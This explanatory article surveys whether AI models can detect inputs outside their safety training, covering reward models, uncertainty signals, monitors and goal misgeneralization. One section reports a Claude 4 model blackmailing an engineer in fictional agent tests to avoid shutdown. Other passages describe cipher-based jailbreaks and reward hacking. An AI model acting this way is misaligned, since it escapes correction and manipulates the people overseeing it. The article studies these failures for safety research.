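# Can AI Models Tell When an Input Falls Outside Their Safety Training?

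## What does it mean for an input to lie outside safety training?

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next word or word fragment. Before release, developers give the model safety training, which teaches it which requests to refuse and which actions to avoid. This training uses a finite set of examples. Once people use the model, it has to handle requests, documents and software tools unlike any of those examples, and what it learned may not carry over. Machine-learning researchers call an input out-of-distribution (OOD) if it is unlike those in a specified training set.

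Developers cannot foresee every input, so a fallback is to detect unfamiliar ones as they arrive. If some measurable signal of uncertainty rises wherever safety training did not settle the right behaviour, the system can withhold its answer or hand the case to a person. This assumes the model is trying to behave well and fails out of ignorance, rather than hiding its uncertainty on purpose, which would be a different problem.

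### How a model gets its safety behaviour

In pretraining, the first stage of training, developers adjust a model to predict each token (a word or piece of a word) from the tokens before it, using an enormous body of text, much of it from the web. The model learns grammar, facts and a good deal of reasoning, but nothing in the objective rewards it for refusing harmful requests. Safety training comes later and gets much less time. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents every stage of building an open model at the Allen Institute for AI. Base training of the 32-billion-parameter version took about 47 days, most of them spent on 5.5 trillion tokens of text. All later training took about nine days and covered mathematics, coding and ordinary conversation as well as safety.

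After pretraining, developers train the model to imitate examples of good answers, a step called supervised fine-tuning. For safety, a typical example pairs a harmful request with a refusal. But good written answers are expensive, and Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) point out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that a property such as harmlessness is hard to capture in a single correct response. People find it much easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one.

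So developers collect comparisons, and fit a reward model to them. A reward model is usually a pretrained language model whose final layer the developers have replaced with one that outputs a single number, the score r(x, y) of answer y to prompt x. The standard assumption ties scores to choices as follows:

P(annotator prefers A to B) = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

If A scores two points above B, the formula predicts that annotators choose A about 88% of the time. If the scores are equal, it predicts 50%. Training adjusts the scores to make the annotators' actual choices as probable as possible. Adding ten points to every answer's score changes no prediction, because only the differences between scores matter.

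The last step is reinforcement learning. The model being trained, called the policy, generates responses, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. Developers subtract a penalty from the score that grows as the policy moves away from its fine-tuned starting point. Without this penalty, Liu and his co-authors explain, the policy may drift into answers that exploit weaknesses in the reward model.

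In practice, training is less orderly than this sequence. Some methods, such as direct preference optimization, learn from comparisons without a separate reward model. Companies also repeat the process many times, and *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes how they keep updating the preference data, safety policies and reward models. Developers still use learned reward models where no automatic checker exists. For example, *Rufus-Air* (2026), a published training recipe, uses one to score the quality of open-ended answers.

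A reward model returns a score for any prompt and answer, even when the prompt is unlike any in the annotators' comparisons. Reinforcement learning uses that score in the same way as scores that those comparisons support well.

### Where abilities outrun safety training

Training coverage is the range of inputs on which safety training determines the right behaviour. It is wider than the list of training examples, because models generalize, but narrower than the range of things a pretrained model can do. *Jailbroken* (2023) gave this gap its usual name, mismatched generalization, which occurs when safety training fails to extend to a domain where the model has abilities. The paper distinguished this from competing objectives, where a model's capabilities and its safety goals conflict. Attacks based on the two ideas succeeded against GPT-4 and Claude v1.3 on every prompt in a collection of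 unsafe requests that developers had used in their own testing. The paper also argued that scale alone would not help. More pretraining expands the abilities that safety training has to cover.

Those two models are long out of date, but later work has kept returning to the same explanation. Enciphered text is a clear example. Models that can decode a cipher have given unsafe answers to some enciphered requests and needlessly refused others.

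A more consequential gap appeared in Anthropic's Claude 4 models. In fictional test scenarios where the model worked as an autonomous agent, it sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) considered whether training had accidentally rewarded such behaviour, and concluded that a gap in the safety data was largely responsible. Nearly all of that data was chat in which the model had no tools to use. They hypothesise that in situations safety training does not cover, the model reverts to behaviour that pretraining made likely, in this case that of AIs in dramatic stories. Consistent with this, Claude misbehaved more often in one scenario when the AI had a name other than Claude, and training on fictional stories about well-behaved AIs reduced the misbehaviour, though none of the stories targeted the test.

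In the attempts to fix this behaviour, how closely the training data resembled the test was evidently a poor guide to how well it would work. Training on some 10,000 transcripts in which the model resisted a very similar temptation only reduced the rate of misaligned behaviour from 22% to 15%. Transcripts in which the model also reasoned about its ethics reduced it to about 3%. A far smaller set of conversations, in which a user faced a dilemma and the model only gave advice, did equally well.

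Safe behaviour may be harder to generalize than competence. In *Why Does Agentic Safety Fail to Generalize Across Tasks?*, Slutzky, Slor and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model to imitate a stronger one on office tasks in customer-management software. In one version the stronger model had safety rules in its instructions, and in the other it had none. On tasks seen in training, the imitation error was similar with the rules (16.5) and without them (15.8). On unseen tasks, it rose to 25.9 with the rules but only to 16.9 without them. The gap was wider still for a simulated quadcopter. They suggest that the safe way to do a task changes more abruptly from task to task than the quick way does. They prove a bound to this effect for a simple class of control problems, although in some cases it is too weak to guarantee that safety is harder to generalize. The experiments cover only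 imitation, and the small language model's one billion parameters are very few by current standards, so I would not assume that the gap is the same size in frontier systems.

*Shortcuts and Boundaries* (2026), by contrast, reports that training a model to respect limits on its authorization carried over to new wordings, and from one overall allowance to separate allowances for each account. When the allowance increased, the model used the extra amount, so it had not simply become more cautious. An input can therefore be absent from the safety data and still fall well within what the training covers. A detector based only on novelty will raise false alarms on such inputs.

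### Strange inputs, open questions and unused knowledge

Some inputs outside the coverage of safety training look unusual, such as ciphers, text in rare languages, or tool output unlike anything in the safety data. These are the most promising targets for a detector because the difference is visible in the text. But unusual inputs aren't necessarily harmful, since a harmless question in a rare language is as far from an English training set as a harmful one.

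Other inputs look ordinary. For example, a robot might learn to make coffee on a work surface that held only mugs and ingredients, then find a vase there when it is in use. Breaking the vase might be bad, good, or unimportant, and the training data are compatible with all three, so even a better analysis of the same data would not show which is right. Developers could add vases to the training set, but the same problem would arise with the next unfamiliar object.

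In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) produced something close to this in language models. They took two copies of one pretrained model and trained each on documents explaining certain preferences about cheese. One set of documents justified the preferences by affordability, the other by a liking for American things. They then fine-tuned both copies on the same chats, which expressed the cheese preferences. Afterwards, the first copy favoured cheaper items in art, transport and fashion, and the second endorsed more pro-American positions on politics and culture. The fine-tuning data had not determined which value the model would learn, and a question about fashion does not look unusual.

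For other inputs, the model has the relevant knowledge, but training fails to bring it out. Wang, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging Reasoning with Guidelines to Elicit and Utilize Knowledge for Enhancing Safety*, fine-tuned Llama models to refuse harmful requests directly. The eight-billion-parameter model's single most probable answer was unsafe for only 3.5% of plainly worded harmful requests, but for between 45.5% and 92% of disguised ones, depending on which of four families they came from. When the researchers sampled 64 answers to each disguised request and kept the best, the range fell to between 5% and 32%. Across their experiments, sampling 128 answers cut unsafe answers by 60% on average.

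They conclude that the model has the knowledge it needs to be safe, but that refusal training does not reliably elicit it. The sampling result is weaker evidence of this knowledge than it looks. If one refusal among the draws is enough, a model that refuses a given request only 5% of the time will refuse at least once in 128 independent draws more than 99% of the time, and such an occasional refusal hardly demonstrates knowledge. Their second experiment is better evidence. Using the same harmful requests, they trained the model to reason through each request under written guidelines before answering, a method they call Safety Reasoning with Guidelines. Its most probable answers to the disguised requests were then unsafe between 0% and 44% of the time, depending on the family. Some of the improvement may come from the stronger model that wrote the reasoning examples, but much of the ability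 was plausibly there already.

The distinction between these situations matters because they produce different signs. Measuring distance from the training text may detect a cipher but will probably miss a vase. Where the data permit several lessons, one could train several models and check whether they disagree, though this works only if they don't all learn the same lesson. If a model refuses in some samples and complies in others, that inconsistency is also a signal.

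### Outside which distribution?

An input is out of distribution only relative to a particular dataset. Pretraining data covers so much of the web that almost any topic, language or style has some precedent in it, but many have none in the safety data. Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) specify in *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* that their test cases lie outside a restricted post-training set, but not necessarily outside pretraining.

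Other work uses the phrase differently. *Trust The Typical* (2026) uses ordinary safe prompts as the reference set, so any harmful prompt counts as out of distribution (OOD). This includes a crude request for bomb-making instructions, even though safety training covers such requests heavily. A detector that does well by this definition can separate harmful prompts from ordinary ones, but it may or may not be able to spot inputs that safety training missed.

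### Uncertainty, and what to do about it

When a reward model gives two answers the same score, it predicts a 50% chance that either will be preferred. Annotators may have seen many such pairs and split evenly, or they may never have seen one, in which case the equal scores are an accident. Uncertainty that comes from a lack of data is called epistemic, and more data would reduce it. An even split among well-informed annotators is irreducible noise, which is common because people have different preferences and the same person is not always consistent. Because the prediction is 50% in both cases, a single probability cannot show whether an input is familiar. Many researchers instead train several models for the same task, called an ensemble, and treat disagreement among them as a sign of epistemic uncertainty.

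A system that detects uncertainty still has to act on it. It can abstain, which means withholding the answer or action, or escalate, which means passing the case to a person or a stronger model. Abstaining is immediate and takes little effort, but it leaves the user without help, and an agent that stops halfway through a task may cause harm by stopping. Escalation can resolve the question of the vase, and the reply can become a new training example. But it also takes someone's time, and the reply may come too late, so the agent needs something safe to do while it waits.

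The warning could come from the policy, through the probabilities it assigns to its words, its stated confidence or the variation between its answers. It could also come from the reward model, if developers keep it running after training, or from a separate monitor. One kind of monitor is a guard model, which classifies conversations as safe or unsafe. Another is an OOD detector, which scores how much an input differs from the training data but does not assess whether it is harmful.

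These sources may share blind spots. Kutasov's team got worse results when they used their preference model (Anthropic's term for a reward model) to select good training transcripts for the blackmail scenarios than when they used a language model prompted to act as judge. They believe the preference model, like Claude, was poorly calibrated on good behaviour in that setting.

### Measuring a warning signal

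Most monitors give each input a score and flag it if the score is above a threshold that an operator picks. Recall is the share of harmful inputs that the monitor flags, and the false positive rate is the share of harmless inputs that it flags.

Suppose a monitor scores four harmful conversations at 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.3, and five harmless ones at 0.7, 0.4, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.05. At a threshold of 0.5, it flags three of the four harmful conversations, a recall of 75%, and one of the five harmless ones, a false positive rate of 20%. Lowering the threshold to 0.25 raises recall to 100% but doubles the false positive rate to 40%.

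AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, summarizes a monitor's performance across all thresholds. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen harmful case scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, with ties counting half. A monitor no better than chance gets 0.5, and a perfect one gets 1. In the example, the harmful conversation scores higher in seventeen of the twenty possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.85.

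A monitor can have a respectable AUROC and still flag too many harmless prompts to be usable. In one comparison in *Trust The Typical*, the detector CIDER reaches an AUROC of 0.79, but at the threshold where it catches 95% of harmful prompts, it also flags 60% of harmless ones. Feng and colleagues therefore use a better measure, which is recall at a 1% false positive rate. But if only one conversation in 10,000 is harmful, even a monitor with that rate flags about a hundred harmless conversations for every harmful one it screens.

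## Can a language model tell from its own outputs that a situation is unfamiliar?

A language model already computes a probability for every token it writes, so checking those probabilities for signs of an unfamiliar situation takes little extra computation. Researchers have also compared the model's repeated answers to the same question, asked it to state its confidence, and examined its internal activations. Most of their experiments test whether a signal can identify wrong answers to questions with an answer key. A signal that does this well can still fail to identify gaps in safety training.

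### Token probabilities

Before choosing a token, a language model gives every token in its vocabulary a score called a logit. A function called softmax then turns the logits into probabilities. If L(y; x) is the logit of token y after the text x, then

P(y | x) = exp(L(y; x)) / Σ_z exp(L(z; x)),

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. Suppose only three tokens have logits large enough to matter, and these are 4, 2 and 1. Their probabilities are then about 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04. The largest of them, the maximum softmax probability, is the simplest measure of confidence. Another is entropy, −Σ P log P, which is zero when one token has all the probability and grows as the probability spreads out.

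Plaut, Nguyen and Trinh (2024), in *Probabilities of Chat LLMs Are Miscalibrated but Still Predict Correctness*, tested the first measure on 15 chat models. They used five sets of multiple-choice questions and two wordings of the instructions, for a total of 642,210 prompts, and recorded the probability each model gave to the letter it chose. They first checked calibration. A calibrated model is right on 80% of the answers to which it gives a probability of 80%. Most of the models were badly overconfident, giving probabilities above 95% even where only 60% of their answers were right. The more accurate models were not better calibrated (the correlation between accuracy and calibration error was −0.07).

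A miscalibrated probability can still help tell right answers from wrong ones. If a model always gave 0.9 to its right answers and 0.8 to its wrong ones, the probabilities would be misleading, but a threshold of 0.85 would separate the two groups perfectly. The researchers therefore also computed the AUROC, which here measures how well the probabilities separate right answers from wrong ones. They then let the models abstain when the probability fell below a threshold, which they chose using only 20 labelled questions. In the scores below, a right answer earns one point, a wrong answer loses two and abstaining earns none, scaled so that a perfect score is 100.

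| Model | Right answers | AUROC | Score, always answering | Score, with abstention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon 7B | 29% | 0.53 | −111.8 | −5.7 |
| Llama 2 70B | 58% | 0.69 | −25.7 | 2.8 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 69% | 0.60 | 7.2 | 12.7 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 81% | 0.83 | 42.5 | 52.0 |
| GPT-4o | 87% | 0.84 | 59.9 | 61.4 |

Falcon's large gain means little, since a model that abstained on every question would score zero. Llama 3.1 70B's improvement is more meaningful. Across the 15 models, AUROC rose with accuracy (correlation 0.81), although Mixtral departs from the trend. All of these models are now old, but the trend suggests that stronger models' probabilities should rank right answers above wrong ones at least as well.

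The overconfidence seems to come from post-training, the stages after pretraining, which include safety training. In *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution*, Plaut reports that base models, which have only been pretrained, are well calibrated, and concludes that post-training distorts the information about uncertainty without erasing it. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* proposes that a base model should be calibrated when it can easily predict, before it starts writing, how its possible answers divide among different meanings. In the paper's experiments, instruction tuning systematically broke this calibration, and so did step-by-step reasoning. The intuition for the second result is that a model cannot foresee the conclusion its reasoning will reach. Since current models usually reason before they answer, the multiple-choice results may make token probabilities look better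 than they are in practice.

One remedy is to use the base model's calibration. In *BaseCal*, Tan, Yang and colleagues feed the post-trained model's finished answer into its base model and take the average probability of the answer's tokens as the confidence. This may well help with factual questions, but the base model has had no safety training, so its probabilities cannot show what the post-trained model's safety training covered.

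### Repeated answers and stated confidence

Token probabilities also reflect choices of wording, so a model that always names Paris as the capital of France may still split its probability between "Paris" and "The capital is Paris". Sampling several complete answers avoids this problem. Self-consistency measures how many of the answers agree with the most common one. Semantic entropy groups the answers by meaning and computes the entropy of the groups. If four of five answers mean Paris and one means Lyon, the semantic entropy is about 0.5 (with natural logarithms), and if all five mean different things it is about 1.6.

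Generating extra answers may not improve predictions much. In one comparison from *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models*, Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues (2026) used each signal to predict whether Qwen3-4B, a small open model, could solve a mathematics problem. They scored the predictions by macro F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and gives equal weight to the problems the model can solve and those it cannot. The lowest token probability in a single answer scored 0.76, self-consistency over five answers scored 0.78, and semantic entropy scored 0.75. Methods that used only the question, without any generated answer, scored at most 0.57.

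The simplest method is to ask the model how confident it is. Feng and colleagues include a prompted uncertainty score of this kind in their benchmark. But a model's stated confidence, like the rest of its output, depends on what training rewarded, and training that rewards only right answers often leaves models overconfident.

A developer can reward honest confidence instead. In one existing method, the model gives an answer together with a confidence s between 0 and 1, and receives

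reward = c − (s − c)²,

where c is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. A right answer at 0.9 confidence earns 0.99, and a wrong one at the same confidence loses 0.81. The best policy is to answer as well as possible and state the true chance of being right.

Luo, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction*, argue that this rewards the wrong property. Selective prediction means letting a model answer only where it is likely to be right, so the model's confidence must rank answers that are more likely to be right above those that are less likely. A model that is right 70% of the time and states 70% confidence on every question is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help decide which answers to withhold.

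Their method, Reinforcement Learning for Selection Reward (RLSR), therefore pools the answers to several questions and ranks them by stated confidence. The answer with the r-th lowest confidence out of N gets the weight

1/N + 1/(N − 1) + … + 1/(N − r + 1).

With four answers, the weights from least to most confident are 0.25, 0.58, 1.08 and 2.08. The model gains an answer's weight if it is right and loses it if it is wrong, so the penalty for a mistake is more than eight times as large for the most confident answer as for the least confident. Luo and colleagues report that this method produces fewer errors at a given answer rate than training for correctness or for calibration, including on tasks outside the training domain. However, the model's stated confidence no longer has to correspond to a probability. An operator who wants a particular error rate must still use labelled examples to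 find the threshold.

### Training a model to predict its own success

Before it starts work, an agent often needs to decide whether to use a tool or ask a person. Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Passive Metric to Active Signal*, a survey of how systems use uncertainty, that a single uncertainty score on finished text comes too late for this decision. Errors also accumulate over a long task, so an agent may be confident about its current step but wrong about an earlier step it relies on.

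Yang and colleagues trained models to make this early decision. The model reads a question and chooses whether to solve it or hand it to a stronger system. To label the right choice for each question, the researchers sampled five answers from the model. A mathematics problem counted as solvable if at least one answer was correct. A multiple-choice science question needed three correct answers, because guessing succeeds more often there. The researchers then used reinforcement learning, with a reward of +1 when the model's choice matched the label and −1 when it did not.

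Training a model on self-assessment may alter the abilities being assessed, so the researchers measured those abilities again afterwards. After supervised fine-tuning on the bare labels, the models kept on average only 34% of their original performance in mathematics and 20% in science. Reinforcement learning preserved essentially all of it. Across six open models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, it also raised macro F1 in mathematics from 0.49–0.74 to 0.75–0.89. Final scores in science were lower, at 0.57–0.69.

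The improvement carried over to the other datasets and domains the researchers tried, which suggests that the models learned something more general than a list of hard topics. But both this method and RLSR need someone or something to grade the answers. Mathematics problems have known answers, whereas a developer would have to judge whether a model should have helped with an unusual request, and those judgments would themselves be additional safety training.

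### Features inside the network

A model turns a prompt into logits by passing long lists of numbers, called activations, from layer to layer. A probe, which is a small classifier trained on activations from labelled examples, reads them directly. Probes leave the model unchanged, but in Yang's mathematics experiments a probe predicted success less well than the model trained by reinforcement learning, scoring 0.70 against 0.84 for the smallest Qwen3 model and 0.71 against 0.85 for the next smallest.

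A sparse autoencoder needs no labels. It is a second network, trained to rebuild each list of activations h from a large dictionary of patterns d₁, d₂, and so on:

h ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …,

where b is a constant. Training pushes most of the strengths f₁, f₂, … to zero, so only a few patterns are active at once. Researchers call these patterns features, and many of them correspond to concepts a person can recognize, such as a programming language or a tone of voice. Counting the active features gives a measure of how complicated an input looks from inside the model.

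*At the Edge of Understanding*, a 2026 study, found that this kind of measure responds to unusual inputs. Language models used more internal concepts, many of them spurious, on prompts with subtle typos and on jailbreak prompts (prompts written to get around safety training) than on ordinary prompts. The study used this finding to build a score for how far a prompt has shifted from familiar data. It also used the score to guide light fine-tuning that brought the activations back towards normal, and reports that the models became much more resistant to attack with no loss of general reasoning.

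The measure can provide a warning before the model writes anything, and it doesn't require labelled examples of danger. But it reacts to typos as well as jailbreaks, and a misspelt recipe request is safe. The extra features may also come from the autoencoder's limitations rather than from the language model. An autoencoder has its own training data, and may use many features on a strange input because it reconstructs such inputs badly. The measure could still be useful for detecting odd text, but it would probably miss cases like the vase example.

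### Sure of the answer, untrained on whether to give it

Suppose someone writes to a model in a cipher and asks how to disable a particular burglar alarm. The model can decode the cipher and has detailed information about the alarm. Its token probabilities are high, its repeated answers agree, and it correctly predicts that it can answer the question. These signals reflect the model's knowledge of burglar alarms, but its safety training may have included nothing to suggest how to treat a request written in cipher.

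A model can also be uncertain in a familiar situation. A hard organic chemistry exam question may leave it unsure of every step, even though its safety training already covered such questions and helping with them is fine. An operator who flagged every uncertain answer for human review would flag many of these and miss the burglar alarm case.

A better approach is to measure uncertainty about the decision itself, for instance by comparing the probabilities that the reply begins with a refusal or with help. This will reveal some gaps. Wang and colleagues' models refused some disguised requests in only a fraction of samples, and anyone who draws several replies can see that inconsistency. However, uncertainty is not conclusive evidence of a gap, because a model may also give inconsistent replies to a borderline request about which well-informed annotators disagree.

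A confident decision is harder to interpret. A model may assign a 98% probability to helping because thousands of examples established that such requests are harmless. It may also reach 98% from pretraining and general instruction-following, if no safety example trained it not to help. Low uncertainty is therefore no evidence that safety training covered the input.

### The agent that ran past the coin

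The video game CoinRun provides a clean test of this problem because the experimenters know exactly which goals the training failed to distinguish. The player starts at the left of a level and must avoid enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), the experimenters always put the coin at the right-hand end during training, so "get the coin" and "run to the right" earned the same reward. When they moved the coin to random places, agents that had learned to run right still jumped gaps and dodged enemies skilfully, but often ignored the coin. This is goal misgeneralization, in which an agent competently pursues a goal that matched the intended one only in training.

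This failure is hard to notice but easy to correct once someone has noticed it. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that placing the coin anywhere in the last fifth of the level during training was enough for the agent to find it anywhere in testing.

Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, tested whether the agent's own uncertainty could do that. They trained one agent with the coin at the end of each level and a second agent, the expert, with the coin in random places. They ran the first agent through 1,000 test levels and let it ask the expert for its next move whenever a signal crossed a threshold. Five of the signals, including the maximum probability and the entropy, were calculated from the agent's probabilities over its possible moves. The agent earned 10 points for reaching the coin and nothing otherwise, and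 the researchers compared methods that asked for help equally often.

Asking based on any of the five signals did better than never asking, with no significant difference between the signals. But the agent asked mostly at the right-hand wall, after it had missed the coin. It rarely asked when it met the coin in the middle of the level, which was the actual change from training.

The researchers then tried Deep SVDD, an OOD detector that trains a network to map familiar observations close to a single point and treats observations that land farther from that point as less familiar. It barely improved on the action probabilities when applied to the screen image. It did better when applied to the agent's internal activations, though its requests had no apparent connection with the coin. Neither version beat an agent that asked at random, with the same probability at every step. Random asking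 was also significantly better than all five signals from the action probabilities.

A further experiment suggests why. The researchers trained two controllers directly on the test levels, which a real developer could not do, to learn when asking helped. One was given the screen and asked on 11.4% of steps when the coin was visible and never when it was not. The other was given only the first agent's internal activations. It asked on 6.1% of steps with the coin visible and 13.4% without, usually near ledges, where many of the coins happened to lie. The researchers conclude that the agent had not represented the coin at all. A controller's failure to use information does not prove that the information is missing, but the explanation is plausible, since the agent never needed to see the coin to earn its reward.

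A 2026 follow-up by Czempin, Trinh and others added a second game, Maze. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) describes a version of this game in which a mouse is trained to find cheese that always lies near the top-right corner, so it can learn to head for the corner instead of the cheese. The follow-up also changed how help worked, so that once the agent asked for it, the expert took over for the rest of the level.

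Plaut reports results for a trained CoinRun agent that had collected the coin about 95% of the time in its original levels. Neither Deep SVDD nor an ensemble beat a baseline that decided at random, at the start of each level, whether to hand over control. The two best methods were the maximum action probability and a rule that gave the agent a fixed chance of asking for help at each step, regardless of what it saw. All of the methods had moderate success at best.

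Under the fixed-chance rule, the agent is more likely to have asked for help the longer it plays. With a 1% chance per step, the probability that it has asked is 39% after 50 steps and 87% after 200. Reaching the coin ends the level, so an agent that is still playing after a long time has probably missed it. The maximum action probability likely succeeds for a similar reason. In the earlier study, it fell below the threshold mostly at the wall, too late to prevent the mistake but early enough for an expert who can take over and go back. Plaut points out that the rule depends on the wrong goal being harmless. If touching the right-hand wall had killed the player, asking for help there would have been useless.

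A language model probably wouldn't miss differences between situations the way this agent did. Pretraining teaches it about vases, burglar alarms and many other things that no reward depended on, so a probe might find a relevant difference in its activations where the game agent had none. But the training levels gave the agent no reason to prefer the coin to the wall, and better perception would not have given it one, so an agent could see the coin clearly and still be confident that it should run past it.

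### Could a model predict its own refusals?

Yang and colleagues' procedure would adapt easily from mathematics to safety behaviour. A developer could sample five replies to a request, record the fraction that were refusals, and train the model to predict that fraction before it replies. This wouldn't require anyone to judge which reply was right. An accurate prediction would show, before any harmful text appeared, that the model was about to comply. A prediction near one half would identify requests that the model sometimes refuses and sometimes answers.

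However, it would not reveal whether the training data also allowed other behaviour. The coffee-making robot could correctly predict that it would knock over the vase. Similarly, Li and colleagues' two models learned different values from the same conversations about cheese. If the first correctly described itself as caring about affordability, that description would not show that the conversations fitted the other value equally well. To report this, a model would need information about what else its training data allowed, which it cannot get from its own behaviour.

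A correct self-description could still help a person find the problem. If the CoinRun agent could report that its goal was to reach the right-hand wall, its developers would see the mistake at once, because they wanted it to get the coin. But they would have to ask before the agent was in a level where the difference mattered, and compare the answer with what they intended. In the vase example, they may never have decided what they wanted to happen to the vase.

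## Does disagreement among reward models reveal missing training data?

A developer can train several models on the same data to investigate what other answers the data would have allowed, which can't be learned by asking a single model. The models should agree where the data determine the answer, but may disagree elsewhere.

Most researchers who use disagreement among models to find missing training data study reward models, because they want to prevent reward hacking. In reward hacking, a policy gets high scores for poor answers by exploiting errors in the reward model. As training changes the policy, its answers become less like those the annotators compared. A signal that detects such answers might also detect live inputs the preference data never covered.

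### Scores that differ without disagreeing

The Bradley–Terry model links scores to annotators' choices with the formula P(annotator prefers A to B) = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)). This probability depends only on the difference between the two scores, so it stays the same if a constant C(x) is added to the scores of all answers to a prompt, even if the constant varies from prompt to prompt. The training data therefore cannot determine the constant. Suppose one reward model scores two answers at 3 and 1, and a second scores them at 13 and 11. Both predict that annotators will choose the first answer about 88% of the time. Their scores for that answer differ by ten points, but this gap does not indicate uncertainty. Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain* that even with infinite data, training could still return any of the equivalent models.

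One repair is to make the models choose the same constant. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, add a small penalty to the training loss for each comparison:

η · (r(x, preferred) + r(x, rejected))².

Scores of 13 and 11 add up to 24, so the penalty is 576η. Subtracting 12 from both gives 1 and −1, which make the same prediction with no penalty. A model that started with 3 and 1 also ends up at 1 and −1. *RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of methods for measuring reward uncertainty, calls this step crucial and often overlooked.

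But the penalty applies only to prompts in the training set, so the models can again drift to different constants on an unfamiliar prompt. The difference between constants might help detect unfamiliar prompts, but it gives no information about which answer is better.

The other fix is a pairwise model, which takes the prompt and answers A and B together and outputs one number that estimates how much better A is than B. Because it doesn't score each answer separately, there are no scores to which a constant could be added. Xu and his co-authors use this approach. It takes more computation because four answers to one prompt make twelve ordered pairs. A developer can also avoid the ambiguity by training on ratings of single answers instead of comparisons, but good ratings are harder to get.

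### Ensembles, Bayesian heads and distance

The simplest way to measure reward uncertainty is to train an ensemble of reward models and take the standard deviation of their scores. The average score is the reward estimate. The reward models usually start from the same pretrained model and are trained on the same data. In Coste, Anwar and colleagues' *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023), the reward models differed only in the order of the training examples and the random starting weights of the layer that outputs the score.

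Because an ensemble of large models needs a lot of memory, Ahmed, Rafailov and colleagues (2024) gave one shared network three output layers, or heads, in *Scalable Ensembling for Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation*. A policy trained with this ensemble performed about as well as one trained with three full reward models, and the ensemble needed one pass through the preference data instead of three. But the full models probably had much in common too, so the result may only mean that an ensemble of similar models can match another that uses more memory.

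A Bayesian linear head produces an uncertainty estimate from a single model. The network turns the prompt and answer into a list of numbers, z, and the head computes the reward as a weighted sum of them. Instead of keeping only the best weights, the method estimates how widely the weights could vary while still fitting the data. In the version that *RewardUQ* tests, the uncertainty is

u(x, y) = √(zᵀH⁻¹z), where H = λI + Σ (z⁺ − z⁻)(z⁺ − z⁻)ᵀ.

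The sum runs over the training comparisons, z⁺ and z⁻ represent the preferred and rejected answers, and λ is the strength of an initial assumption that the weights are near zero.

Suppose z has two coordinates, λ is 1, and there are 99 comparisons. In each comparison, the answers differ by one unit along the first coordinate and not at all along the second. H is then 100 in the first direction and 1 in the second. The uncertainty is therefore 0.1 for an answer one unit out in the first direction, but still 1, its value before training, for an answer one unit out in the second. Comparisons reduce uncertainty only for features on which the answers differed. A feature that depends only on the prompt cancels in z⁺ − z⁻, so no number of comparisons will reduce the uncertainty about its weight.

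*Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (2026) extends the Bayesian approach with a reward model that infers a distribution over rewards from a few demonstrations given at test time.

A linear head has a weakness far from the data. If an answer lies ten times farther out in a familiar direction, its score and its uncertainty both grow tenfold, so the model seems as sure as before in relative terms. A Gaussian-process head avoids this by making uncertainty depend on distance from the training examples. Xu's team first limit how much the network's layers can distort distances. They then pass the network's final activations h through a large set of fixed random cosine functions, which gives a new list φ(h), and compute

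u = √(1 + λ φᵀΣφ).

Σ is a matrix calculated from the training pairs. It makes u close to 1 for pairs near the training pairs and larger for pairs farther away. The model divides its preference score by u, which brings the predicted probability closer to 50% on unfamiliar pairs. For example, a preference score of 2 corresponds to a probability of 88% when u is 1, but 81% when u is 1.4. Each prediction takes one pass through one network.

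Uncertainty of this kind can follow distance very closely. *The Alignment Auditor* (2025), which infers a distribution over reward functions, inserted irrelevant keywords into prompts and reports a correlation of 0.989 between the variance of the reward and the Mahalanobis distance from the training data. This distance accounts for how widely the data spread in each direction. The strong correlation is not very surprising, because in a Bayesian linear head zᵀH⁻¹z is itself a squared distance of this type. Irrelevant keywords also do not change which answer is right, so if an operator used the variance as an alarm, many of the alarms on these prompts would be false.

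### Combining the scores

Reward models are often used for best-of-N sampling, in which the policy writes N answers and the system returns the one with the highest score. This requires no further training of the policy, but Liu and colleagues explain that a larger N makes it easier to find an answer that scores highly because of an error in the reward model.

A cautious system can lower uncertain scores before it chooses an answer. *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback* (2025) ranks answers by the lower end of each score's confidence interval. An answer that scores 2 give or take 1.5 then ranks below one that scores 1 give or take 0.2, because its lower end is 0.5 and the other's is 0.8.

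For ensembles, Coste and his co-authors compared three rules:

- The mean averages the members' scores.
- Worst-case optimization takes the minimum.
- Uncertainty-weighted optimization takes the mean and subtracts λ times the variance.

These looked like separate rules of thumb until Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derived them all from one formula:

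effective reward = −β log E[exp(−r/β)],

where E is the average over the possible rewards r, such as the scores from an ensemble.

To derive the effective reward, imagine an adversary who reweights the ensemble members to make the answer's average score as low as possible. Departing from equal weights adds a penalty of β times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of the new weights from equal weights. KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another. The effective reward is the lowest possible sum of the weighted average score and the penalty. When β is very large, the weights stay nearly equal and the effective reward is close to the mean score. As β approaches zero, the penalty disappears and the effective reward approaches the minimum score. If the scores follow a normal distribution, the effective reward is exactly the mean minus the variance divided by 2β.

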